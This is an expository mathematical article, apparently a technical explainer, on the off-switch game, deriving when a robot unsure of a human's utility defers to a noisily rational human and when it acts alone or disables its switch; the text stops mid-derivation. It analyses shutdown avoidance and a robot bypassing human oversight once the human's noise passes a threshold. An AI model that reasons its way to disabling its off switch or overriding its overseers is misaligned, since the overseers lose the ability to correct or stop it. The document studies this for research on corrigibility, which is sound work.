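# When a robot defers to a noisily rational human in the off-switch game

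## The game, the robot's belief and the human's noisy choice

The off-switch game is a small mathematical model of a machine that a person can turn off. A robot could take some action, but it does not know how much the person it works for would value that action. It can act, shut itself down, or announce the action and let her decide. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced the model in *The Off-Switch Game*, a preprint from the University of California, Berkeley. The conference version, *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), appeared in the proceedings of IJCAI, a large conference on artificial intelligence. The researchers asked when a robot built to serve a person would leave its off switch working. The answer depends on how unsure the robot is about what she wants and how reliably she picks what is good for her. If she never errs, the robot does best to wait for her decision.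 But real people make mistakes, and the more randomly they choose, the less the robot gains by waiting, until it does better to decide alone.

### Why a machine might disable its switch

Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep thinking machines in check by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from a dispute over whether a capable machine would allow this. Some hold that a machine has no reason to resist shutdown unless somebody programs a drive for self-preservation into it. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives it a reason, because a machine that is off cannot achieve the goal. Stuart Russell, one of the paper's four authors, puts it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Even without anything like fear, a machine that maximises expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes,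 weighted by their probabilities) will disable its switch whenever doing so raises that average.

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues looked for a way to change an agent's utility function so that the agent would allow shutdown but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best this approach achieves is an agent that is indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Such an agent would disable the switch if doing so had even a small side benefit. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lists some other proposals, such as keeping the agent from ever learning that people can shut it down, or giving it a preference for being off. In the off-switch game, the agent is instead uncertain about the utility function and treats humans as the ones who know it.

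Such a robot has no utility of its own. It works for the human's utility and treats its current estimate of that utility as open to revision. Her reaching for the switch is evidence that the estimate was too high. A lightning strike that cuts the power carries no such evidence, so the robot has no reason to leave itself exposed to lightning. Standard planning theory largely leaves out this distinction. In a Markov decision process, the usual model of step-by-step planning, an agent that is unsure of its reward function and cannot learn more about it behaves exactly as if the reward were the average of the candidate functions. That condition fails when someone who knows the reward controls an off switch, because the agent can learn about the reward from how that person uses it.

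In a later interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell described the off-switch game as an example of an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows at the start. He called assistance games primarily an analytical tool, and did not think that building current systems as solutions to them would by itself do much about existential risk. The results below are therefore best read as exact statements about what a certain kind of ideal agent would do.

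### Players, moves and payoffs

U is the human's utility from the robot's proposed action, and she gets 0 if the robot ends up off. Setting the shutdown utility to 0 loses no generality, because only differences in utility matter to the choice. U therefore measures how much better or worse the action is for her than having the robot off.

The game runs as follows.

1. Chance draws U from a probability distribution. The human learns U, and the robot does not.
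2. The robot makes one of three moves. It can act, which bypasses the human (disabling the switch is one way to do this). It can shut itself down. Or it can defer, which means telling her what it proposes to do and waiting.
3. If the robot defers, the human either allows the action, and the robot carries it out as announced, or switches the robot off. If the robot has acted or shut itself down, she has no decision left to make.

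| Robot's move | Payoff if the human would switch it off | Payoff if the human would allow the action |
|---|---|---|
| Defer | 0 | U |
| Act | U | U |
| Shut itself down | 0 | 0 |

Both players receive the payoff in the table, so they have no conflict of interest, but they differ in what they know. Suppose the robot is tidying a house and could throw out a box of old papers. If the papers are clutter, U is positive. If the human's birth certificate is in the box, U is negative, and she knows which it is. The model assumes that she can't just tell the robot what she wants in advance, because she can't write her utility function down correctly. This assumption is realistic for most human preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add in a footnote that even a robot with perfect knowledge of her tastes could lack some fact about the world that she has, and so choose an action that she knows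 to be disastrous. The uncertainty about U can therefore concern her tastes or the contents of the box, and the mathematics is the same in both cases.

The robot's belief is a probability distribution over U, the action's value. Its mean μ is the robot's best estimate of U, and its standard deviation σ measures how unsure the robot is. The game also assumes that chance draws U from this same distribution, so the robot's uncertainty is always well calibrated. This assumption is stronger than it looks, and most of what follows depends on it.

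The game is deliberately simplified. The robot can ask the human or disable the switch without penalty, asking takes no time, there is only one human and one possible action, and the game ends after one round. The paper mentions several such complications and leaves them for later work.

### The incentive to defer

Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U to her. A deferring robot obtains U with probability π(U) and 0 otherwise, so deferring is worth E[π(U)·U] on average, where E stands for the expectation under the robot's belief. Without the human, the robot can do no better than the larger of E[U] = μ, from acting, and 0, from shutting itself down. Call this better option the fallback: act when μ is positive, shut down when μ is negative. The incentive to defer is the difference:

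Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

The robot defers when Δ is positive, takes the fallback when Δ is negative, and is indifferent between them when Δ is zero.

A rearrangement shows where the incentive comes from. Δ is the smaller of two advantages, the advantage of deferring over acting and the advantage of deferring over shutting down:

Δ = min( E[−U·(1 − π(U))], E[U·π(U)] )

If the robot's best guess is that the action is good, whether it should defer depends on how deferring compares with acting. The advantage of deferring over acting grows with every harmful action the human stops and shrinks with every useful one she stops.

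The running example is a robot whose belief about U is Gaussian, with mean μ = 1 and standard deviation σ = 2. The action looks good on average, but there is a 31% chance that U is negative. Acting has an expected value of 1 and shutting down is worth 0, so the robot would act if it didn't defer. Deferring is therefore better only if its expected value is more than 1.

### A human who never errs

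In this model, a rational human allows the action exactly when U is not negative. The robot gets U when she allows the action and 0 when she blocks it, so deferring to her is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that Δ is then never negative, whatever the robot believes. Deferring is better than acting by the average harm she prevents and better than shutting down by the average benefit she allows, and neither amount can be negative. If the belief gives some probability to positive values of U and some to negative values, both amounts are strictly positive, and deferring is the only optimal move.

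For the running example the gain is easy to compute. With Φ for the cumulative distribution of the standard Gaussian and φ for its density,

E[max(U, 0)] = μ·Φ(μ/σ) + σ·φ(μ/σ) = 0.691 + 0.704 = 1.396 (rounded)

Acting is worth 1, so Δ = 0.396. The human contributes only by preventing harm, so Δ is also the expected harm prevented. The action would do harm in 30.9% of cases, and the harm in those cases averages 1.28, which gives 0.309 × 1.28 = 0.396.

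"The Off-Switch Game" compares the theorem to a classic result in decision theory that free information never has negative expected value to someone who can act on it. The human's decision in effect reveals the sign of U, which is all the robot needs to choose between action and shutdown. Deferring still helps when the robot is already confident. With μ kept at 1 and σ reduced to 0.5, the robot is about 98% sure that the action is good, and it still gains by deferring. But the gain is only about 0.004, so very little human error is enough to eliminate it.

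### A human whose choice has nothing to do with U

If the human instead allows the action with a fixed probability p, whatever the action is worth, deferring to her yields p·μ. Since p is between 0 and 1, p·μ is between 0 and μ and can't exceed the larger of the two, so Δ is never positive. It is zero only when μ is zero or when she always does what the robot would have done anyway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this benchmark reproduces the indifference that Soares and colleagues had found, and they trace the failure to treating the human as part of the environment.

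In the running example, a rational human switches the robot off 31% of the time, and deferring to her gains 0.396 compared with acting. If a device instead switches the robot off at random 31% of the time, deferring is worth 0.691, a loss of 0.309 compared with acting. The device's shutdowns are unrelated to whether an action deserves one. For a robot with this belief, the connection between the human's shutdowns and the actions that deserve them is worth 0.704. Deferring to a fair coin is worth only 0.5, so Δ = −0.5.

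### A robot that already knows

In the remaining benchmark, the robot is certain that U equals some number u, and the human is still arbitrary. There are two cases.

- If u is positive, the fallback is to act, which is worth u. Deferring is worth π(u)·u. So Δ = −(1 − π(u))·u, the probability that she wrongly stops the action times what the action is worth.
- If u is negative, the fallback is to shut down, which is worth 0. Deferring is worth π(u)·u, so Δ = −π(u)·|u|, the probability that she wrongly allows the action times the harm it does.

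Neither expression can be positive, and each is zero only if the human is sure to choose correctly. A robot certain of U therefore defers only to a rational human (Corollary 1 of the paper). If the action is worth 1 and she chooses correctly 99 times in 100, the robot loses 0.01 on average by deferring, which is enough under the rules of the game for it to act without her.

The formula printed in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' proof has the expressions for its two cases swapped. It gives Δ as −u·(1 − π(u)) for negative u and u·π(u) for positive u, which makes Δ zero or positive everywhere. A robot with no uncertainty would then be willing to defer to anyone, which is the reverse of what the corollary asserts. The conference version has the same error. Exchanging the two expressions corrects the proof, and the corollary still holds.

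The corollary requires the human to be rational only at the one value u that the robot is certain of. Even a flawless human gives this robot no positive reason to defer, because she can tell it nothing new and Δ is exactly zero. (Wängberg and colleagues restate the corollary with a positive Δ, which slightly overstates the incentive.) With such a human, the certain robot is therefore indifferent, which is the result the model set out to improve on. A positive incentive to defer requires both uncertainty in the robot and judgement in the human.

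### Errors that depend on the stakes

Real people choose less reliably than the rational human but more reliably than a coin flip. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduce the problem with an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They write that it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler could hardly tell if something went wrong with its driving. They add that the argument depends on the child's limited reasoning and would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

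To get a handle on the middle ground they need a formula for π(U), and they take the logistic one:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

A human who chooses this way is called Boltzmann-rational, or noisily rational. The noise parameter β sets how noisy her choices are. As β shrinks towards 0, the formula approaches the rational human's rule, except at U = 0, where both options are worth the same and she picks each with probability one half. As β grows without limit, π(U) approaches one half for every U, so her choices become almost random.

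The odds are easier to work with than the probability. The odds that she makes the right choice are exp(|U|/β) to 1, so they grow by a factor of about 2.7 each time the stake |U| grows by one β. The odds of an error therefore fall exponentially as the loss grows. The paper's description of the probability of a wrong decision as proportional to the exponential of the loss is loose, because the exponential applies to the odds and decreases with the loss. With β = 1, the error rates are:

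| Stake (size of U) | Error rate | Odds of the right choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 1 | 27% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 148 to 1 |

The human chooses almost at random when the stakes are small and very reliably when they are large, so her overall reliability depends on which stakes come up. Under the running belief, the stakes have a one-third probability of being below 1, where she errs more than a quarter of the time, and only about a 2% probability of being above 5.

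β has the same units as utility. Saying that someone has a β of 1 means nothing until one knows the scale on which U is measured, and if all utilities doubled, the same person would have a β of 2. Only the ratio of U to β enters the formula. A human with β = 2 facing a stake of 2 errs 27% of the time, exactly like a human with β = 1 facing a stake of 1.

Papers on the off-switch game, including *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026), keep to the original convention, in which a higher β means more noise. In much of the machine-learning literature, β stands for the inverse quantity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), for example, calls β a rationality coefficient, so a higher β means a more reliable person. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) does the same and describes the Boltzmann-rational assumption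 as the standard model of human decision-making in its field.

### Where the formula comes from

Psychologists and economists used the logistic rule long before roboticists did. In *Quantal Choice Analysis*, the economist McFadden (1976) traces the rule to two separate lines of work. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a random-utility model, in which a person comparing two things draws a random value for each, scattered around its true average, and picks the one with the higher value. Thurstone assumed the scatter was Gaussian, which gives the curve of choice probabilities that statisticians call probit.

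In 1959, R. Duncan Luce started instead from the axiom that the odds between two options should not change when further options become available. It follows that each option has some positive desirability v, and that people choose it with probability v divided by the sum of the v's of all available options. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) explain in *LESS is More* that taking v to be the exponential of the reward gives the rule known in robotics as the Boltzmann model. The name comes from physics. *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)* (2014) points out that the formula has the same form as the probability of finding a physical system in a state of given energy, with the noise scale in place of temperature.

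The two lines meet. Jacob Marschak and H. D. Block showed in 1960 that some random-utility model lies behind every rule of Luce's type, and A. Marley later found a simple explicit construction. McFadden proved that, when the random terms are independent and identically distributed, one distribution alone will do. His survey calls it Weibull; the more usual name now is Gumbel, or extreme-value. For the off-switch game the derivation is short enough to give whole. Let the human perceive the action as worth U + ε₁ and shutdown as worth ε₂, where each ε independently falls below t with probability exp(−exp(−t/β)). She allows the action if U + ε₁ exceeds ε₂. For a given value t of ε₁, this has probability exp(−exp(−(U + t)/β)). Substituting y = exp(−t/β) and averaging over t gives

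π(U) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−y)·exp(−y·exp(−U/β)) dy = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

The noisy human acts like someone who measures U with some error and allows the action whenever the measured value is positive. The error has mean zero and a standard deviation of about 1.8β.

The ε's in the formula can be interpreted in two ways, and whether the robot should always defer depends on which is right. Economists usually treat them as real features of people's tastes that the researcher cannot see. McFadden remarks that a single person drawing new random utilities at each choice is formally equivalent to a researcher drawing people at random from a population whose tastes differ but stay fixed. On this reading, nobody is making mistakes. If the human stops an action with a positive U, she has a reason that the analyst left out, so the ε's belong in her payoff. Theorem 1 then applies in full, and the robot should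 always defer. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the payoff is U alone, and a choice that goes against U counts as an error. The choice data could be identical in the two cases, so a robot cannot tell from such data alone whether it is watching noise or preferences missing from its model.

### What the rule assumes about her

The best-known objection to Luce's axiom is that adding a near-duplicate option distorts its predictions. This cannot happen in the off-switch game, where the human always has exactly two options. In McFadden's example, people choosing between a pony and a bicycle are also offered a second bicycle in another colour. The axiom predicts that fewer of them will choose the pony, merely because there are now two bicycles. Bobu and colleagues tested a version of this online with routes around an obstacle. With one route on each side, 47.5% of participants went left. With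 two more routes on the right, the Boltzmann model predicted that this share would fall to 23%, but it fell only to 41%. This is a serious defect in a robot that learns from human movements, because near-duplicate options are very common in that setting.

However, the axiom does not support the logistic rule in this game, because any choice probabilities over two options satisfy it. The logistic form comes entirely from the decision to make desirability exponential in U. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) instead derives the Boltzmann rule from maximum entropy, by fixing how far the human's choices fall short of the best available on average and otherwise assuming as little about her as possible. For a single two-way choice at a known stake, this argument does not support the rule either, since the average shortfall already determines the error rate. It does support the rule when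 the shortfall is averaged over many decisions with different stakes, and it then gives one β for all of them.

Using a single β assumes that a person's errors become exponentially rarer as the stakes rise, at the same rate for every kind of decision. A toddler in a car does not get better at judging the driving as the danger grows, and the formula can represent the child only by making β very large compared with anything at stake, which makes the child's choices nearly random. The rule is also symmetric, so the human is exactly as likely to allow an action worth −3 as to block one worth +3. This leaves out the nervous person who stops everything unfamiliar and the bored one who clicks "allow" without reading. The robot is also assumed to know β. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) acknowledges the rule's practical and theoretical appeal but argues that inferring people's values accurately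 takes richer models of bounded rationality. Wängberg and colleagues consider both the logistic rule and the Gaussian belief often unnatural, and rework the game so that it needs neither.

They also object that someone who errs at random is not a player in the game-theoretic sense. They instead describe the human as fully rational but with a randomly chosen utility function, so that she maximises U with some probability and −U otherwise. This change does not affect any expected payoff, so treating the human as the function π, as Agrawal and colleagues do, is enough to work out when the robot defers.

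Under the logistic rule, a robot certain of a nonzero U never defers to a human with any noise, because such a human might err however large the stakes are. An uncertain robot may or may not defer. In the running example, the gain from deferring, Δ, is 0.396 when β is 0 and falls steadily to nearly −0.5 when β is very large. There is therefore exactly one noise level above which the robot stops deferring and acts on its own.

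## How the incentive to defer falls as the human's noise grows

Under the logistic rule, more noise always makes deferring less attractive, whatever the robot believes about U. Suppose the action is worth +3. As β rises, the probability that the human allows it falls towards one half, so the robot gets the 3 less often. If the action is worth −3, the probability that she allows it rises towards one half, so the harm happens more often. In both cases U·π(U), the average payoff from deferring at that value of U, falls. The same is true for every other nonzero value of U, so the average over the robot's belief falls too. The fallback doesn't involve the human, so its value doesn't change.

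### The rate of the fall

Calculus turns this argument into a formula. The logistic function s(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) has slope s(1 − s), and here z = U/β, which changes with β at the rate −U/β². So

dπ/dβ = −(U/β²)·π(1 − π)

Multiplying by U and averaging over the belief gives the rate at which the incentive to defer changes:

dΔ/dβ = −(1/β²)·E[U²·π(1 − π)]

The quantity inside the expectation is zero when U = 0 and positive otherwise. Δ therefore falls strictly as β grows, unless the robot is certain that U is 0. (We can differentiate inside the expectation because U²π(1 − π)/β² is at most 0.44 for all U and β.) The proof requires the robot's belief about U to have a finite mean, but the belief need not be Gaussian, symmetric or continuous.

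We can picture this result by describing the human's choice with random utilities, as *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli et al., 2025) does. The logistic human allows the action when U + βε is positive, where ε is a random number, symmetric about zero, whose distribution doesn't depend on β. Raising β scales up the noise without changing U, so the noise more often gives the sum the opposite sign from U.

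### Where the curve starts and ends

As β shrinks to 0, Δ approaches its value for a rational human, E[max(U, 0)] − max(μ, 0). At the other extreme π(U) approaches one half for every U, so deferring is worth μ/2 and

Δ → μ/2 − max(μ, 0) = −|μ|/2

The coin toss loses half of the action's expected value if the robot would otherwise act, and lets through half of the expected harm if it would otherwise shut down. Δ approaches this limit slowly. For large β, the logistic curve is nearly a straight line through one half, π(U) ≈ 1/2 + U/(4β), which gives Δ ≈ −|μ|/2 + E[U²]/(4β). In the running example, with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, E[U²] is 5, so at β = 20 Δ is still about −0.44, compared with the limit of −0.5.

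Suppose the belief has a non-zero mean and gives some probability to both signs of U. Δ then starts above zero, by Theorem 1, and falls continuously and strictly to below zero as the noise grows, so it is zero at exactly one noise level, the deference threshold β*. The robot defers when the human's noise is below β* and takes its fallback when it is above. For a Gaussian belief, β* equals σ²/(2|μ|), which is 2 in the running example.

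A belief with mean zero and weight on both signs has no threshold. Its Δ also starts above zero, but it falls towards zero and stays positive at every finite β. Such a robot therefore defers to anyone whose choices are even slightly better than a coin toss. Acting and shutting down are both worth 0 to it, so it loses nothing on average by letting the human choose at random, and it gains if her choices track U at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues correctly state in their text that deferring is optimal at mean zero for every combination of σ and β they plot, but their caption for the same plot describes the robot as indifferent between all three moves, which is true only if σ is zero or β is infinite.

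If the robot's belief puts all its weight on one side of zero, Δ is zero when the human is rational, because the human would only confirm the fallback, and negative as soon as there is any noise. This is true of a robot that knows U exactly, and also of one that knows only that U lies somewhere between 1 and 10. Uncertainty about how good an action is gives the robot no reason to defer unless it is also uncertain whether the action is good at all.

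### Splitting the incentive into two parts

The formula for dΔ/dβ gives the direction of the change but little sense of what the robot is weighing. Theorem 2 in the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues makes this clearer by expressing Δ, for a Gaussian belief, as a gain from the human's judgement minus a loss from letting her interfere.

The derivation begins with a fact about averages that holds for any belief. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, which is positive when the two quantities tend to be high together:

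E[π(U)·U] = μ·E[π(U)] + Cov(U, π(U))

What this implies for Δ depends on the fallback, so take the two signs of μ separately.

If μ is positive, the fallback is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting it gives

Δ = Cov(U, π(U)) − μ·(1 − E[π(U)])

and 1 − E[π(U)] is the probability that she switches the robot off.

If μ is negative, the fallback is to shut down, which is worth 0. There is nothing to subtract, and μ = −|μ|, so

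Δ = Cov(U, π(U)) − |μ|·E[π(U)]

where E[π(U)] is the probability that she lets the robot go ahead.

In both cases |μ| multiplies the probability that the human overrules what the robot would have done on its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this event a correction. One formula therefore covers both signs:

Δ = Cov(U, π(U)) − |μ|·Pr(correction)

The Gaussian assumption is needed only for the covariance. Stein's lemma states that if X is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², and g is a smooth function that doesn't grow too fast, then

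E[(X − μ)·g(X)] = σ²·E[g′(X)]

The left side is the covariance of X and g(X), so the lemma relates how closely g(X) follows X to the average slope of g. It is named after the statistician Charles Stein and is usually cited to Stein (1981), *Estimation of the Mean of a Multivariate Normal Distribution*, which estimates the error of a guess at several Gaussian means. *Time-Reversible Bridges of Data with Machine Learning* (2024) proves the one-dimensional case in three steps, using integration by parts.

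1. Differentiating the Gaussian density p(x) gives p′(x) = −((x − μ)/σ²)·p(x). Hence (x − μ)·p(x) = −σ²·p′(x).
2. The expectation E[(X − μ)·g(X)] is the integral of g(x)·(x − μ)·p(x), which is now −σ² times the integral of g(x)·p′(x).
3. Integration by parts moves the derivative from p to g and changes the sign. The boundary terms vanish because p falls to zero at both ends. What remains is σ² times the integral of g′(x)·p(x), or σ²·E[g′(X)].

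The choice rule π lies between 0 and 1, so it certainly doesn't grow too fast. Putting it in place of g gives Theorem 2:

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(correction)

Here π′ is the slope of the choice rule, the rate at which the human becomes more willing to allow the action as U rises.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the theorem correctly, but a sentence in their proof reverses two cases. They write Δ as σ²·E[π′] plus the smaller of −μ·E[1 − π] and μ·E[π], and say the minimum is −μ·E[1 − π] when μ is negative. That expression is then positive, so it can't be the smaller one. Taken literally, the sentence would make Δ positive for any human whose choices improve with U, however noisy, and there would be no threshold. The same error appears in the conference version. Their proof of Corollary 1 contains a similar reversal, and both are harmless once corrected.

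### What the two parts measure

|μ|·Pr(correction) is what the robot would lose if corrections came just as often but had nothing to do with U, like power cuts. It depends on how often she overrules the robot and not on whether she is right to. The covariance, σ²·E[π′], is the credit she earns for overruling it in the right cases. If her choices ignore U, the slope is zero and only the loss remains. If the slope is negative on average, because she tends to stop good actions and allow bad ones, the robot shouldn't defer to her under any Gaussian belief, however uncertain it is.

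A rational human's choice rule is flat except at U = 0, where it jumps from 0 to 1, so its average slope over the robot's belief is the belief's density at zero. In the running example, that density is 0.176. Multiplying it by σ² gives 0.704, the value the robot got from the connection between her shutdowns and the actions that deserve them.

For the logistic rule the slope is π′ = π(1 − π)/β, so

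E[π′] = E[π(1 − π)]/β

The quantity π(1 − π) is largest, at one quarter, when she is equally likely to choose either option, and close to zero when her choice is nearly certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude from this that a completely predictable human gives the robot less reason to defer. Predictable here means that the robot can foresee her decision without knowing U, in which case it learns nothing from seeing her decide. A rational human is perfectly predictable to anyone who knows U, but the robot doesn't know U, so her decision can still inform it.

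Under a belief with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, for example, deferring to a rational human gains only 0.004. She would nearly always allow the action, so the covariance is just 0.027 and the cost of corrections 0.023. A human who was sure to stop this robot whatever U was would be just as predictable, but Δ would be −1. A logistic human can't be predictable in that way when the robot's belief is Gaussian with a positive mean, because she allows the action more often than not.

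E[π′], which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues loosely describe as a measure of the human's rationality, is better read as a measure of her rationality over the range of U that the robot considers possible. For the same person and β, this average slope can be large under one robot belief about U and almost zero under another.

The two factors in E[π(1 − π)]/β also can't vary independently. More noise makes her choices more random, which raises π(1 − π) towards one quarter, but dividing by β eventually outweighs this increase. When the noise is large, E[π′] is close to 1/(4β).

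### The running example in numbers

Theorem 2 makes Δ easy to compute. Take β = 1 and the running belief. The formula needs the average of π and the average of π′ over a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 2. These averages have no simple closed form, but a short sum is enough. Go through the whole numbers from −8 to 10 as values of U, weight each by the belief's density there, and add up. Near the centre of the belief the terms come from these values:

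| U | Density of the belief | π(U) | π′(U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.121 | 0.269 | 0.197 |
| 0 | 0.176 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.199 | 0.731 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 0.176 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 3 | 0.121 | 0.953 | 0.045 |

The spacing looks crude, but for functions this smooth it is accurate to about six decimal places. The full sums are E[π] = 0.6477 and E[π′] = 0.1405. The human therefore switches the robot off with probability 0.3523, and

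Δ = 4 × 0.1405 − 1 × 0.3523 = 0.210

The same calculation at other noise levels gives the rest of the curve.

| β | Covariance, σ²·E[π′] | Cost of corrections, \|μ\|·Pr(correction) | Δ | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.704 | 0.309 | 0.396 | Defer |
| 1 | 0.562 | 0.352 | 0.210 | Defer |
| 2 | 0.398 | 0.398 | 0 | Defer or act |
| 4 | 0.233 | 0.441 | −0.208 | Act |
| infinity | 0 | 0.500 | −0.500 | Act |

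(The entries for β = 0 differ in the last digit only because of rounding.)

The incentive to defer falls from 0.396 at β = 0 to zero at β = 2. About three quarters of this drop comes from the fall in the covariance, as the human's interventions become less informative, and the rest comes from her stopping the robot more often.

A robot with mean −1 and the same standard deviation has the same values of Δ, but it shuts itself down wherever this one acts. Agrawal and colleagues prove that this holds for every belief and its mirror image, provided the human is as likely to allow an action worth x as to block one worth −x. The logistic rule meets this condition, but a nervous human who blocks too much does not. Under the condition, replacing U by −U throughout subtracts μ from both the value of deferring, E[π·U], and the value of the fallback, so the difference between them stays the same.

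### Whether her decision would change the robot's mind

When the fallback is to act, Δ = E[−U·(1 − π(U))]. Dividing this by the probability that the human switches the robot off gives minus the average of U in the cases where she does. That average would be the robot's estimate of the action's value if it saw her reach for the switch. So the robot defers exactly when seeing her reach for the switch would bring its estimate of U below zero.

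In the running example, the robot's estimate of the action's value begins at 1. If a rational human presses the switch, the estimate drops to −1.28. It drops to −0.60 if the human has β = 1, and to zero if β = 2. With β = 4, a press lowers the estimate only to 0.47, so the robot would still think the action worth taking and has no incentive to defer.

In the off-switch game, the robot must decide whether to defer before the human has made her decision. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that hears an order first and then chooses whether to follow it. Over many rounds, it learns the human's preferences from her orders. She picks them by the same Boltzmann rule, with β again standing for noise. They measured the robot's advantage over one that follows every order, and proved that the best possible robot never does worse than the obedient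 one. The two robots behave identically only if the human is rational.

In the long run, that advantage is larger when her orders are worse, which matches Δ falling as β grows. But noisier orders also carry less information about what she wants, so the robot takes longer to learn when to disobey. In simulations with ten available actions, the advantage over an obedient robot eventually rose higher with a noisier human, but it took longer to get there and could be smaller early on. The one-round off-switch game lacks this effect because the robot's belief is fixed before the human chooses, so extra noise only weakens its incentive to defer.

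### Why a little noise costs little

In the running example, Δ falls by 0.186 as β rises from 0 to 1 and by another 0.210 as β rises from 1 to 2. Δ falls slowly at first, dropping only 0.003 between β = 0 and β = 0.1.

To see why, write the loss from noise as the stake times the error rate, averaged over the belief:

loss = E[ |U| / (1 + exp(|U|/β)) ]

Let f be the density of the belief and measure the stakes in units of β, so that U = βz. One factor of β comes from the size of the stake and another from the change of variable:

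loss = β² · ∫ |z|/(1 + exp(|z|)) · f(βz) dz

The fraction is negligible once z is more than about 10 in size. If β is small, every stake that matters is therefore close to zero, and f(βz) is nearly f(0) throughout. What remains is a standard integral. ProofWiki's *Definite Integral to Infinity of x over Exponential of x plus One* gives its value as π²/12, where π is the number 3.14159… and not the choice rule. Positive and negative values of U contribute one such integral each, so

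loss ≈ (π²/6)·β²·f(0) ≈ 1.64·β²·f(0)

The square of β appears because less noise makes errors both rarer and less harmful. With β = 0.1, the human in the running example chooses wrongly in about 2.4% of cases, and each wrong choice loses 0.12 on average. Halving β would roughly halve both numbers. If she were instead wrong in 2.4% of cases regardless of the stakes, the loss would be about 0.044, fifteen times as much. The logistic human's errors therefore seem harmless at low noise mostly because of the assumption that she makes them when little is at stake.

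The approximation needs a belief with a continuous density around zero. If the belief puts no probability near zero, the loss vanishes even faster as β shrinks. The approximation also loses accuracy quickly as β grows. For the running example, it gives 0.072 at β = 0.5, where the true loss is 0.063, and 0.290 at β = 1, where the true loss is 0.186. It overestimates the loss because it treats larger stakes as if they were as likely as stakes near zero.

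A cruder bound holds at every noise level and for every belief. The stake times the human's error rate is at most 0.28β, which it reaches at a stake of about 1.28β, where she errs 22% of the time. Noise of size β therefore reduces the average gain from deferring by at most 0.28β. A robot that would gain 0.396 by deferring to a rational human will still gain something by deferring to a noisy one if β is below about 1.4.

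## The exact threshold between deferring, acting and shutting down

For a Gaussian belief and a logistic human, the noise level at which the robot stops deferring has a one-line formula. Agrawal and colleagues proved that if the belief has mean μ and standard deviation σ > 0, and the human's noise is β > 0, then

Δ ≥ 0 exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

and Δ = 0 exactly when the two sides are equal. Solving for the noise gives the deference threshold:

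β* = σ²/(2|μ|)

In the running example this is 4/2 = 2.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues came close to this result in 2017. Their condition for deferring to be optimal is that E[π′] exceeds (|μ|/σ²)·Pr(correction). This is correct, but β appears on both sides, inside averages that have no closed form. The condition can be checked numerically for a particular case, but it doesn't show where the threshold lies. They drew the boundary as a black line in their plots and gave no equation for it. A simple equation does exist, which is a little surprising because Δ itself has no simple formula at most noise levels.

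In one of Agrawal and colleagues' examples, a software agent can launch an advertising campaign, and its belief about the campaign's value has mean 0.48 and standard deviation 1. The marketing manager who oversees it has β = 1. With this standard deviation and β, the agent defers for any mean up to 0.5, so it asks the manager first, but it gains only about 0.007 by doing so. With a mean of 0.52, it would launch the campaign without asking.

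### The published proof

Write f_m for the Gaussian density with mean m and standard deviation σ. Agrawal and colleagues' proof has five steps.

1. A belief and its mirror image have the same Δ, so it is enough to consider μ ≥ 0. The fallback is then to act.
2. The advantage of deferring over acting is minus the average of U·(1 − π(U)). For the logistic rule this is Δ = −∫ x/(exp(x/β) + 1) · f_μ(x) dx.
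3. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(−x/(2β)) turns it into W(x)·exp(−x/(2β)), where W(x) = x/(exp(x/(2β)) + exp(−x/(2β))). The function W is odd, meaning that W(−x) = −W(x).
4. Multiplying a Gaussian density by an exponential gives another Gaussian with the same spread and a different mean, up to a constant. Precisely, exp(tx)·f_μ(x) = exp(tμ + t²σ²/2)·f_m(x) with m = μ + tσ², as one can check by completing the square. Here t = −1/(2β), so the mean moves down by σ²/(2β).
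5. This leaves Δ = −K·∫ W(x)·f_m(x) dx, where m = μ − σ²/(2β) and K is a positive constant. If m is zero, the density is symmetric about zero and the integral of an odd function against it vanishes. If m is positive, the integral is positive and Δ is negative. If m is negative, Δ is positive.

So the sign of Δ depends only on whether μ is above or below σ²/(2β). In the running example, the shifted mean m is −1 when β = 1, zero when β = 2, and 0.5 when β = 4.

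The paper justifies the last step by noting that a Gaussian with positive mean has more of its probability above zero than below, but this isn't quite enough by itself. Because W rises and then falls, a lopsided distribution could have most of its probability above zero and still give a negative integral. A Gaussian with positive mean also has f_m(x) > f_m(−x) at every positive x, so each pair of points x and −x makes a positive contribution and the integral is positive.

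### Who is the better judge

The same formula comes out of a comparison between the robot's judgement and the human's, with no integrals to evaluate.

Suppose somebody tells the robot how large U is but not whether it is positive or negative. Call the size x. The robot now has to weigh +x against −x, and its belief gives odds of f_μ(x)/f_μ(−x) = exp(2μx/σ²) in favour of +x. Its fallback is the right choice whenever U has the same sign as μ. Hence

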